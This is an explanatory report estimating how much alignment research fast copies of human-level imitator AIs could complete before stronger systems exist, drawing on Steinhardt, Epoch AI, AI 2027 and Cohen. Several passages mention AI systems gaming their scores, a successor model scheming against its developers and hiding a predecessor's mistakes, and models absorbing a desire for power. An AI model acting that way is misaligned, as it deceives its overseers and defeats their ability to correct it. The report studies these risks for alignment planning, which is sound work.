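# How much alignment research sped-up human-level imitators could deliver before stronger systems are built

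## The proposal and the quantities that decide it

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their builders and users intend, and the research field that works on it. Much of the field's worry is about systems more capable than any that exist. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him pretty well aligned, but that he remained very worried about later ones. Researchers with this worry most want to prevent a takeover by AI systems, of a kind that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, calls flagrantly contrary to the intentions and interests of the systems' designers and users.

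One proposal for finishing alignment research before stronger AI systems are built is to have machines do most of it. Developers would build AI systems that imitate capable human researchers, then run many copies at faster than human speed to work on aligning the stronger systems. Whether this could work depends on how much research the copies could finish in the time available and how much research alignment requires.

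### Bob, a million times faster

In a 2021 comment on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Edouard Harris put the proposal in a very simple form while trying to restate an argument from the thread. He imagined a smart man called Bob, whom we trust to want the best for humanity, and supposed that we could copy Bob's brain into software and run it at a million times its normal speed. One year remains before someone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can), though Harris noted that the sped-up Bob would already be one. Bob would have a million years, by his own clock, to find some action that would get the world through safely, and the argument is that he would surely find one.

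Since nobody can copy Bob's brain, Harris added a second step, which is to train a model on Bob's actions until it responds to each situation as he would, and then speed up the model instead. The model will inherit Bob's intelligence, and it will also inherit his trustworthiness provided that the training does not introduce some new reason to deceive. On this reading, the scheme speeds up a system that people trust but that is otherwise too weak to help.

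Hubinger replied that he was not proposing this. A model that only acts like Bob may have learned some other goal that happens to produce Bob-like behaviour in training, and he thought such a model clearly unsafe to scale up. He wanted a model whose goal really is imitation, and he thought theory could show what a safe system of that type would look like. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime pessimist about alignment, replied to Harris that good enough copies of Bob would come many years too late.

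The most relevant version of the idea came from another commenter, johnswentworth, who replaced Bob's world-saving action with ordinary alignment research. He argued that an AI imitating people who work on alignment is at least as likely as they are to solve it, and perhaps more likely, because the imitations may have more time. His argument requires the AI to do the kind of research those people would actually do and to imitate them correctly. The argument becomes riskier if either condition isn't fully met.

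### Why hand the research to imitators

An imitator is an AI system trained to do what a particular person or group would do in the same situation, rather than to maximise a score. It is human-level if a single copy, leaving aside its speed, is about as good at research as the people it imitates. A stronger system is one more capable than those people.

The case for using AI researchers of any kind begins with a shortage of labour. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Alignment MVP* (2022) that alignment had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let computing power be turned into alignment progress. He thought the AI would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines can work faster and try more things in parallel. It also would not have to act in the outside world, so it could meet a lower standard of alignment. In 2023 OpenAI adopted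 a similar plan. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever that meant to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, use it to solve the rest of the problem, and finish within four years. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a similar reason for automating the work: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and safety research has to keep pace.

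*Can we safely automate alignment research* (Carlsmith, 2025) adds an argument that compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. People could try to build it unaided, or they could first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term Carlsmith takes from Leike), which is an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Building the MVP should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the MVP and then finish the job with its help. But people who could build the MVP might not be able to build an aligned superintelligence unaided. The argument is sound as a comparison of the two routes, but it doesn't show that either would produce an aligned superintelligence before a less careful developer builds a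 superintelligence.

None of this requires the AI researcher to be an imitator, but imitation is supposed to add a reason for trust. An AI trained to maximise a score on research tasks may learn to produce whatever earns the score, while one trained to act like a careful and honest researcher has a safer target. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six published arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human extinction, and conclude that all six fail. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents imitation as much riskier. Humans have goals of their own and are not always benign, it argues, so a model that learns from their writing can absorb malice and a desire for power along with the skills, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that it behaves well in every context. The two positions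 conflict less than they seem to, because a model of everyone who ever wrote online inherits a good deal that a model of one well-chosen researcher would not.

### Emulations, predictors and present agents

Harris moved from a copied brain to a trained model in a couple of sentences, and people discussing the plan often confuse the two with each other and with the AI agents that companies already sell. The three resemble people for different reasons, so evidence about one may be of little use in judging another.

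A whole brain emulation would act like Bob because it reproduced the workings of his brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines one as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Making one requires recordings of the brain's activity, a map of its structure, and a simulation with some kind of body. All of these have improved a lot since 2008, but no method has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any organism's neurons at once while resolving single cells and single spikes. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), and doubts remain about whether the project is feasible. Unless AI progress slows a great deal, an emulated Bob will probably not be available in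 time for the plan.

Here, an "imitator" is a model that would act like Bob because it was trained to predict what he wrote and did. Carlsmith describes this as a fast path to an alignment MVP if it works. Developers would train an AI on enough of Bob's existing output and trust it to keep acting like him even where nobody can check the results. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this is possible, in principle or in practice. The developers would have Bob's papers and messages but not his thoughts, and they may not have many papers or messages. A model can also match everything Bob has already done and still act differently from him on new kinds of problems, which is where the plan would use it.

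Today's AI agents begin as something close to imitators, but later training changes that. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that in their initial training they learn to continue text as a human would, with no explicit notion of maximising a reward, and that a given prompt tends to call up a particular human persona. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on a set of tasks, so the training target becomes a high score rather than the behaviour of any particular person.

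Almost all experimental evidence on automated research comes from agents of this kind. They already do some alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that agents could reduce ten measurable faults in other models. Findings about speed and running costs should carry over to imitators fairly well, since an imitator would probably be a neural network of the same general type. Findings about skill are less certain to carry over, because much of the agents' skill may come from reinforcement learning. Some faults may not carry over at all. For example, an agent that has learned to game its score is poor evidence that an imitator of an honest researcher would cheat.

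### Research-years and serial years

Bob's million years come from a multiplication that also works for more modest cases. A research-year is what one full-time human researcher does in one calendar year. The speed-up is the number of research-years that one copy completes in a calendar year, so it depends on working hours as well as speed of thought. A person in a full-time job works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a copy that thought at human speed but never stopped would have a speed-up of about four.

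The interim is the calendar time between the first usable human-level imitators and the first stronger systems. It ends when anyone builds a stronger system, even a developer who never used imitators.

Some research can proceed side by side, while other research has to wait for earlier results. Serial years measure the waiting kind: they are the length, in research-years, of the longest chain of work in which each step depends on the one before. Two formulas then give the supply:

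serial years available = speed-up × interim

total research-years = copies × speed-up × interim × share given to alignment

If 100 copies all work on alignment with a speed-up of 10 during an interim of half a year, they supply 100 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 research-years. But no single line of thought can run for longer than 10 × 0.5 = 5 serial years. The table shows this case alongside Bob's and two others.

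| Case | Copies | Speed-up | Interim | Share on alignment | Total research-years | Serial years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's Bob | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 year | all | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| A million Bobs at human speed | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 year | all | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| The small example | 100 | 10 | half a year | all | 500 | 5 |
| The same, mostly on other work | 100 | 10 | half a year | one tenth | 50 | 5 |

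The top two rows supply the same total years of work but differ in how many of those years are consecutive. Harris's Bob can spend a century on a theory, discover that it was wrong, and start again several thousand times. The million Bobs at human speed have only one year each. The thought experiment owes much of its appeal to putting the whole multiplication into speed, which increases both total and consecutive years, while extra copies increase only the total.

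Reducing alignment's share by moving nine tenths of the copies to other work, such as making AI more capable, cuts the total from 500 to 50 but leaves the serial years at 5, because any of the ten remaining copies can still carry one line of thought from start to finish. This assumes that the developer divides up the copies rather than each copy's time. If every copy spent only a tenth of its time on alignment and no other copy continued its work in between, the serial years would also fall, from 5 to half a year.

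The serial formula is sometimes more useful when solved for the required speed-up or interim length. If some part of alignment needs 20 research-years of sequential work and the interim lasts six months, the copies need a speed-up of 40. At a speed-up of 10, a developer would have to extend the interim to two years, and buying more computers to run more copies would not help.

Both formulas give upper bounds, because they assume that every copy stays as good as the person it imitates, that the hundredth copy adds as much as the first, and that no one has to wait for an experiment to finish.

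### Empirical and conceptual research

The number of serial years alignment needs depends partly on the kind of research required. Empirical alignment research tests ideas through experiments on AI systems, such as training a model in a new way and measuring whether it deceives less. Conceptual alignment research depends on finding the right theory or concepts, with little experimental feedback. Carlsmith's examples include improving the theory of agency, identifying ways that AI could become dangerous, and building the overall argument that a given system is safe.

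Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, separates empirical from conceptual work slightly differently. He defines empirical work as designing and running experiments once someone has settled what to aim for, and conceptual work as settling that aim, including choosing what to measure. Inventing a good test for deception is therefore conceptual work, even though people who run experiments usually do it. His third type is the engineering task of making a particular system more aligned. He expects AI to take over empirical work sooner than conceptual work, because conceptual work gives no verifiable signal of what counts as progress. He thinks that if conceptual research could be automated well, the alignment problem would be approximately solved.

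Experimental and conceptual research depend on different quantities in the formulas. Many copies can run experiments at the same time, but each experiment takes as long as the computers need, however fast the researcher thinks. Conceptual work seldom has to wait for computers, which Carlsmith mentions as one reason it could be easier to automate. If its insights also have to come one after another, speed matters far more than the number of copies. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. People from these two camps could accept the same figures for copies, speed-up and interim and still disagree completely about whether they suffice.

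### Where the views part

On the optimistic view, large numbers of human-level researchers would be enough, since each generation of AI would have to align only a slightly more capable successor. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, joshc (2025) imagines 10,000 emulated researchers working at ten times human speed and surpassing the whole field's work to date within months. On a rival view, alignment needs long sequences of thought in which each step depends on earlier ones, and these could not be finished in a short interim at any plausible speed-up. joshc concedes in a footnote that this may be right. Yudkowsky thinks the imitations would break down, dangerously, before they had done enough work for either calculation to matter.

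These views differ on how long an imitator keeps doing what the person would have done, and on how many of the needed steps must be done in sequence. They also depend on how much limited computing power, slow experiments and the difficulty of coordinating many workers would hold fast researchers back. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes cases in which limits on parallel work only slow an AI-driven surge in technology, and others in which they prevent it. Another dispute is whether anyone could tell good alignment research from bad once machines produced it in bulk.

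The amount of alignment research also depends on how long the interim before stronger systems lasts, and how much of the imitators' labour a developer in a race would spare for alignment. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect superintelligence to follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training language models on human feedback, told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down. According to Patel, the hope behind current plans is that AIs will find the solution while that rapid progress is already under way.

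## How many research-years fast copies could supply

How many research-years copies could supply depends on how many of them a developer's computers can run and how fast each one works. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt estimated both for the large language models of 2030. His method should also apply to imitators, though he wasn't writing about them, because it uses only the computing power needed to run a large neural network and the speed at which it runs.

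### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

To compare model output with human thought, Steinhardt first measured both in tokens, the words or parts of words that language models write in. He estimated that people think at 380 words a minute, based on a 2016 study. This is similar to the rates at which people read and listen, about 300 and 400 words a minute. Counting four tokens to three words, he got a human thinking speed of about 500 tokens a minute.

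The comparison depends heavily on using 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought. The same study found that people think in flashes of words, which would come to about 4,200 words a minute if spelled out as whole sentences. By that measure, a model that seems to think five times as fast as a person would think less than half as fast.

Steinhardt tried the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. A forward pass, the calculation that produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10^11. The computation that went into training would therefore pay for about 9 × 10^11 forward passes:

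9 × 10^11 tokens ÷ 500 tokens per minute ≈ 1.8 × 10^9 minutes ≈ 3,400 years of thought

He compared running costs with training costs because whoever trains a model still has the computers afterwards, and can use them to run copies.

Steinhardt expected a 2030 training run to use about 10^28 operations, some 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Under the standard scaling law for language models, developers use additional computation partly to train a larger model and partly to train it on more data. The computation needed to produce one token then grows with the square root of the training computation, and so does the number of tokens the model could produce with as much computation as its training used. The square root of 33,000 is about 180. Steinhardt added a factor of 4 because GPT-3 had been four times too large for the computation used to train it, and he estimated 2.5 million years of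 thought.

Steinhardt then allowed for a shortage of good training text, which lowered the factor of 180 to about 100. The rounded factors (3,400 × 4 × 100) give 1.4 million years, and he settled on 1.8 million. His range from the 25th to the 75th percentile was 0.4 to 10 million. Holden Karnofsky, another forecaster, had earlier estimated that the computation used to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky assumed a training run a hundred times larger than Steinhardt did, but Steinhardt would have put the figure for a run of that size closer to 18 million.

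He forecast that models would think five times as fast as humans, with a range from half to twenty times. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, almost the same as his estimate for human thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200. Larger models would run more slowly and better hardware would speed them up, but he was very unsure which effect would be larger.

Steinhardt also estimated that a million copies pooling what they learned could take in 2,500 years of experience a day. Training on this new experience would help imitators in some ways, but it could also change how they act, and the plan depends on their continuing to act like Bob.

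### Trading copies for speed

A developer can also run fewer copies and make each one faster by splitting every step of a copy's calculation across more chips. The chips finish each step sooner but work less efficiently. Steinhardt's rule is that k³ copies can become one copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies that each think at five times human speed can become one copy that is 25 times as fast, which is 125 times human speed.

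The exchange reduces the total. Those 125 copies did 625 years of thinking in a calendar year, and the fast copy does 125. In general, multiplying the speed by s divides the total by the square root of s:

new total = old total ÷ √s

Doubling the copies' speed reduces the total research-years they supply by 29 percent, and increasing it tenfold reduces them by 68 percent. If alignment needs long chains of work in which each step depends on the last, a developer might gladly accept this loss.

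Steinhardt appears to have misapplied his own rule for exchanging copies for speed. He wrote that instead of 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, a developer could run a fifth as many, or 360,000, at 125 times human speed, and each would finish a year's work in three days. But his rule divides the number of copies by 125, which leaves about 14,400. Together, these would do 14,400 years of thinking in three days and 360,000 years in 2.4 months, while the original copies would do 1.8 million years in 2.4 months. Total output therefore falls fivefold, and he seems to have applied that reduction to the number of copies.

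Hardware limits how far the exchange can go. Steinhardt thought a developer could in theory raise speed at least a hundredfold this way, but he estimated a practical gain of about thirtyfold for GPT-3 on the chips of the time. Newer chips may allow less, because they calculate much faster than they move data. By his figures, a measure of the speed available through splitting fell about twelvefold between NVIDIA's A100 chip of late 2020 and its H100 of 2022.

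Human supervisors would also have trouble keeping up. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. A supervisor would have to step in once every several hours if the model ran at five times human speed, and about every 15 minutes at 125 times.

### A total budget and a yearly rate

Steinhardt's 1.8 million years is the total amount of thinking the copies could do with the computation used in training. How soon they could finish it depends on how long training took. If training took 1.2 years, about the longest Steinhardt allowed for, the same computers would need another 1.2 years to do that much thinking. That is equivalent to running 1.5 million copies at human speed, which is Steinhardt's own figure, or 300,000 copies at five times human speed.

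He also wrote that the copies could finish all 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. To do this, the developer would have to run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, which takes six times as many computers as the 1.2-year training run used. A developer that had trained the model in 2.4 months would already own enough computers; otherwise it would have to buy or rent the rest. Steinhardt thought an organisation with strong reasons might increase its number of copies tenfold by adding hardware.

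A six-month interim makes this distinction important, since only the computation that a developer can carry out within those six months counts.

His years are also longer than research-years, because he divided by all the minutes in a calendar year, including nights and weekends. Each is worth about 4.4 research-years. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* makes this conversion and finds that matching his forecast would take about 40 million people working normal hours for 2.4 months. The world has around 30 million software engineers. His 1.8 million years equal about 7.9 million research-years, and a copy that thinks at five times human speed does about 22 research-years of work per calendar year.

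### Estimates from 2025

Many later discussions use two numbers from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) applies them to an imaginary company with 200,000 automated researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. In one calendar year, these researchers supply 200,000 × 50 = 10 million research-years, and a single line of work can run for 50 serial years. These figures don't determine how much faster AI research would go, because the researchers would still need computers for their experiments.

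The factor of 50 describes a copy's rate of work more than its speed of thought. It already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock, and some gain from sharing information well and handing easy tasks to weaker models. Without the factor of 3, each copy would work at most 17 times as fast as a person does during working hours. One must multiply Steinhardt's speeds by about four to account for nights and weekends, but doing the same with the factor of 50 would count those hours twice.

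In *Slow corporations*, each fast copy needs about ten H100s, the NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit of AI computing power, so 200,000 copies need 2 million. The imaginary company has 10 million and uses the rest for experiments and training. Its researchers are all as good as the hundred best in the world. The post allows that the first automated researchers might be fewer and slower than this if each task takes a lot of computation, and that the larger numbers would come after costs had fallen. If the interim before stronger systems is short, waiting even a few months for cheaper copies would use up much of it.

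A second estimate from 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute for eight hours a day produces about 240,000 tokens, so simple division gives about 80 million digital workers.

That division assumes a model's token accomplishes as much as a token's worth of human thought. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, while an hour of human thought is equivalent to about 30,000 tokens. When Epoch AI counted by tasks instead, it estimated only 2.4 to 24 million workers. It then combined the two methods to estimate 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the company's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's would give only about 100,000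 workers.

The extra tokens reduce the copies' speed as well as their number. A model that needs ten tokens where a person needs one must write ten times as fast as the person thinks to keep pace. Steinhardt noted that models were verbose but did not correct his figures for it. The correction for imitators could be larger or smaller than for GPT-5, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. An imitator might write as tersely as the researcher it copies, or it might need long reasoning to reach conclusions that the researcher reached without writing anything down.

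The next table converts these estimates to research-years per calendar year. The Steinhardt rows assume that the copies run on the computers used for a 1.2-year training run. Epoch AI's digital workers work eight hours every day of the year, so each supplies about one and a half research-years.

| Estimate for one developer | Copies | Speed-up | Research-years per calendar year | Serial years per calendar year |
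|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's 2030 model at human speed | 1.5 million | 4.4 | 6.6 million | 4.4 |
| The same at 5 times human speed | 300,000 | 22 | 6.6 million | 22 |
| The same at 125 times human speed | 2,400 | 550 | 1.3 million | 550 |
| AI 2027 | 200,000 | 50 | 10 million | 50 |
| Epoch AI on OpenAI in 2025 | not given | not given | 10 million (0.6 to 440 million) | not given |

The totals are surprisingly close, between 1 million and 10 million research-years a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Steinhardt and Epoch AI both rely on the same figure of 380 words a minute, and the top of Epoch AI's interval is almost a thousand times the bottom. The serial years differ by a factor of 125 even within Steinhardt's forecast, depending on how the developer arranges the same computers.

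### What the hardware of 2026 could run

Newer estimates count chips directly. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI chips could be made using projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since this memory currently limits chip production. They then multiply the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can serve. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools.

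With the most capable current models, these chips could supply the weekly working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That would take roughly 33 to 170 million agents, since an agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as the upper bound. The smaller numbers are a better guide for imitators of top researchers, because a model good enough to replace them is unlikely to be among the cheapest to run.

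Many of these chips do not exist yet. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the chips in Li and Bye's projection arrive at that pace, those made in 2025 and 2026 would make up a little over a third of the three-year total. Those two years' chips could run about 12 to 60 million top-model agents worldwide, once companies have built data centres to hold them.

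No single developer owns all of today's AI chips, and the leading labs together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If one developer held a tenth of today's chips and used a fifth of them (the same fraction as in *Slow corporations*) to run AI researchers, it could run about 240,000 to 1.2 million agents. The lower figure is close to AI 2027's 200,000 copies.

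The number of copies that could be run is rising quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast chips can read memory and exchange data, and these speeds have improved more in newer chips than the speed of arithmetic has. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity would roughly double during a six-month interim. Since the new chips would arrive gradually, the copies would complete about one and a half times as many research-years as a fleet of constant size.

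Token generation speeds are already near the top of Steinhardt's range for 2030. NVIDIA compares its systems on recorded coding-agent sessions in which each user receives 160 tokens a second from DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is 9,600 tokens a minute, about 19 times his rate for human thought. But running each agent faster still reduces a system's total output. At 160 tokens a second, the GB300, the chip that Li and Bye use as their unit, produces as little as a thirtieth as much output per megawatt as NVIDIA's newest system, so a developer that ran every agent this fast might get fewer agents than their count suggests.

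The speed-up from generating 160 tokens a second depends on how many tokens the work takes. If an hour of human work takes 100,000 tokens, the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the agent finishes it in about ten minutes. Running day and night, it would complete about 25 research-years in a calendar year. If the same hour takes a million tokens, the agent needs an hour and three quarters. It would then work more slowly than a human, but would still complete about 2.5 research-years in a calendar year by running day and night. These figures leave out the time the agent spends waiting for programs and experiments to run.

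None of this shows that today's agents are human-level researchers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its publications, includes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. The chip counts are therefore estimates of how many imitators a developer could run if it had them and if they needed about as much computing power as current agents.

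The copies would also have to compete with paying customers for chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of their projected hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A developer that reserves chips for research gives up a share of that income.

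### Supply in a six-month interim

The table below shows this report's own calculations, which apply the formulas for total research-years and serial years to an interim of half a year. The figures count all research by the copies, including work on topics other than alignment.

The middle case assumes 200,000 copies, as in AI 2027, which is slightly below the 240,000 to 1.2 million agents estimated above for one developer. Its speed-up of 25 assumes 160 tokens a second and 100,000 tokens per hour of human work. The low case assumes that imitators cost ten times as much to run as in the middle case and need a million tokens per hour of human work. The high case combines a million copies with AI 2027's speed-up of 50. In the last row, the developer applies Steinhardt's exchange to the high case with k = 3, replacing every 27 copies with one that runs nine times as fast.

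| Case | Copies | Speed-up | Total research-years in six months | Serial years in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 2.5 | 25,000 | 1.25 |
| Middle | 200,000 | 25 | 2.5 million | 12.5 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 50 | 25 million | 25 |
| High, with copies traded for speed | 37,000 | 450 | 8.3 million | 225 |

Even the low case gives a large total of 25,000 research-years. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier AI companies had a combined staff of about 10,000 in 2025, and those people would need two and a half years to do that much work. But each copy in the low case could do at most the equivalent of 15 months of human work on a single line of thought.

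Serial years are much scarcer. In the middle case, the copies would not have time to solve the earlier example problem, which needs 20 research-years of sequential work, despite supplying 2.5 million research-years of labour. The high case would provide barely enough serial years, and it requires copies to write about twice as fast as in NVIDIA's comparison or to do the same work with half the tokens.

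The last row would leave time for ten such problems one after another, but it is the most speculative. If an hour's work still took 100,000 tokens, each copy would have to write about 2,900 tokens a second, some 18 times the speed in NVIDIA's comparison. Steinhardt's rule also assumes that a developer starts from the speed at which its chips produce the most text in total. A developer that already runs its copies faster than that has traded away some total output for speed, so it could speed them up by less than the rule implies.

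## The view that human-level researchers would be enough

In 2019, Michael Cohen asked on an online forum whether enough imitations of people, running much faster than people do, could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AGI. He included a design for the imitators that was much more precise than training a model on one person's behavior. Cohen's later paper with Hutter argues that imitation learning is probably safe.

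### Recording people at keyboards

Cohen would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them pictures, videos and sound files, and let them respond at the keyboard. They could be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions. Each keystroke is an action, and whatever the people see or hear between keystrokes is an observation. An algorithm then learns the group's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next keystroke after any history of observations and actions.

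The algorithm starts with a set of candidate policies that includes the true one, and it gives each candidate π a prior probability w(π). After T recorded steps, it keeps the candidate for which this product is largest:

w(π) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(a_T | h_T)

Here a₁ is the first action, h₁ is everything that came before it, and so on. A candidate ranks highest if it was plausible to begin with and assigned high probability to what the people typed.

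The developer then freezes the winning policy and runs many fast copies of it. A frozen policy runs quickly because the computer no longer tracks all the competing policies. Cohen thought running it would be safe if the recording was long enough. He noted that the exact method needs unlimited computing power, so developers would have to approximate it.

He wanted the copies to stop dangerous AI, perhaps by making global coordination and policing possible. Someone would still have to convince every serious AGI lab to stick to imitating humans, which he thought hard but not hopeless. One commenter suggested imitating AI safety researchers instead and letting the copies solve the remaining safety problems. That job is more limited than policing, which would require watching every developer indefinitely, because the research could stop once developers had a safe way to build stronger systems.

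Another commenter doubted that the imitators would arrive in time, arguing that an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much narrower goal than human-level AGI and takes more specific and more expensive data to train. If that is right, someone may build a stronger system before the first usable imitator exists, which would leave no time for imitators to do alignment research beforehand.

### No worse than the people they imitate

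The argument that johnswentworth made in reply to Hubinger applies to the commenter's version of Cohen's plan. Suppose a group of alignment researchers would solve the problem within t years with probability p(t). More time cannot make them less likely to have solved it, so p never falls as t grows. Copies that do exactly what these people would do have the same p, but with a speed-up of s they get through s × t years of work in t calendar years:

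p(s × t) ≥ p(t)

With a speed-up of 25 and an interim of six months, the copies' chance of success is p(12.5 years), while the people's is p(0.5 years). Anyone who would trust these researchers with the problem should therefore be at least as willing to trust the copies. But a pessimist can accept that the copies' chance is at least as good and still think that both chances are close to zero.

The argument fails if the copies do a different kind of research from the people they imitate. For example, if a developer copied careful theorists and then had the copies work on raising benchmark scores, p would no longer describe the copies' chances of success.

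The copies must also remain correct imitations for all s × t years. A higher speed-up gives them more time to work but also lengthens the period over which they must stay faithful, which weakens the argument a little. The fastest fleet considered earlier would complete 225 serial years of work in six months, and there is no record of how a real researcher thinks after two centuries of work.

Cole Wyeth argues in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* that imitation is worth the difficulty. He divides alignment into two parts. The AI must model a person in enough detail to understand what the person values, and it must reliably care about those values, which is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. Imitation needs only the first part, because a faithful model of a person already pursues what that person values. Wyeth admits that making the model faithful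 would take a lot of difficult engineering and theory. Developers could then run it faster as hardware improved, which would give them an effectively superhuman alignment researcher they had reason to trust.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a related use of a model that predicts the world. Users would ask the model to predict what a long research process would have produced in a world where that research took place. They would not have to simulate the researchers year by year, but the model would still have to work out the results, which may take just as many steps.

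*What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers* points out a practical obstacle. Users would need to modify the model's internals to make it assume a world in which AGI doesn't take over and the researchers succeed. Researchers had done this for simpler assumptions but, according to the post, were not close to doing it for one so complicated.

### Aligning only the next system

A general method for aligning any superintelligence might take an enormous amount of research, but optimists think human-level imitators could leave most of it to their successors.

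Leike made this argument in *Alignment MVP*. He wrote that humans may not be able to solve alignment once and for all. They could pursue the less ambitious goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help align more capable ones, and work up from there to a full solution if one exists. The main downside he saw was that once people can build an automated alignment researcher, they may easily be able to build a system that speeds up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, because the two kinds of research involve much the same daily work. He thought machine learning research would probably be automated anyway, in which case his plan would not change the overall pace. In 2023 he added that he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that people only had to solve the easier problem of aligning the next generation of AI systems.

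*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out the steps of such a plan before criticising it. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1. They also estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. Agent N+1 then does the same for Agent N+2, and people do a smaller share of the research each time. The first agent must not be scheming. Supporters hope that each agent will be able to do the research needed to align the next, provided the next is only a little more capable.

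This greatly reduces what the first imitators have to do, but it adds handovers, and each one can fail. If each handover independently had a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance of ten in a row going well would be about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be about 90 percent. The real chances are probably not independent, since a more capable successor might catch its predecessor's mistakes, and a secretly misaligned one would have reason to hide them. Cotton-Barratt similarly worries that practical methods used without better theory may fail to transfer each time a new generation of AI is built.

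*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) objects that fully automated alignment research is almost a contradiction in terms. If people build an AI to do all later alignment research and then step back, building it was their last alignment work, and from then on the system is either aligned with humanity or it isn't. The paper allows a possible exception for research that faithfully simulates human beings, because that is arguably a way of getting more human input. Imitators could therefore escape the objection while they do the research themselves, but not after they hand it over to a successor that isn't an imitator, so they would have to make sure the first such successor was aligned.

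### Statements from 2026

Leike, now at Anthropic, restated the plan in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. He wrote that aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, but that developers only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. They could understand its work because alignment research is their own field. If humans could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, he argued, a human-level automated researcher could too.

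He thought such a researcher would exist soon. Anthropic's model Claude was writing almost all the research code, and it could run standard experiments mostly by itself. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI assistants. This implies they thought the assistants raised each remaining person's output by at least 11 to 33 percent.

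That is far from a speed-up of 25, and it measures something else, because people were still choosing what to work on. The assistants were also agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the poll is weak evidence of how good an imitator would be. Leike acknowledged that research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, might be hard to automate. He suggested making up for poor taste by having models try many things, then keeping and replicating the interesting findings. This would use a lot of computing power, but it would suit a developer with many copies.

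When a reader worried about how well models would judge such questions, Leike described an approach close to imitation. He said a human-level researcher doesn't have to go far beyond what people can do, so developers can simply collect data from alignment researchers. He was unsure how to get well past human level and was content to leave that to the automated researcher.

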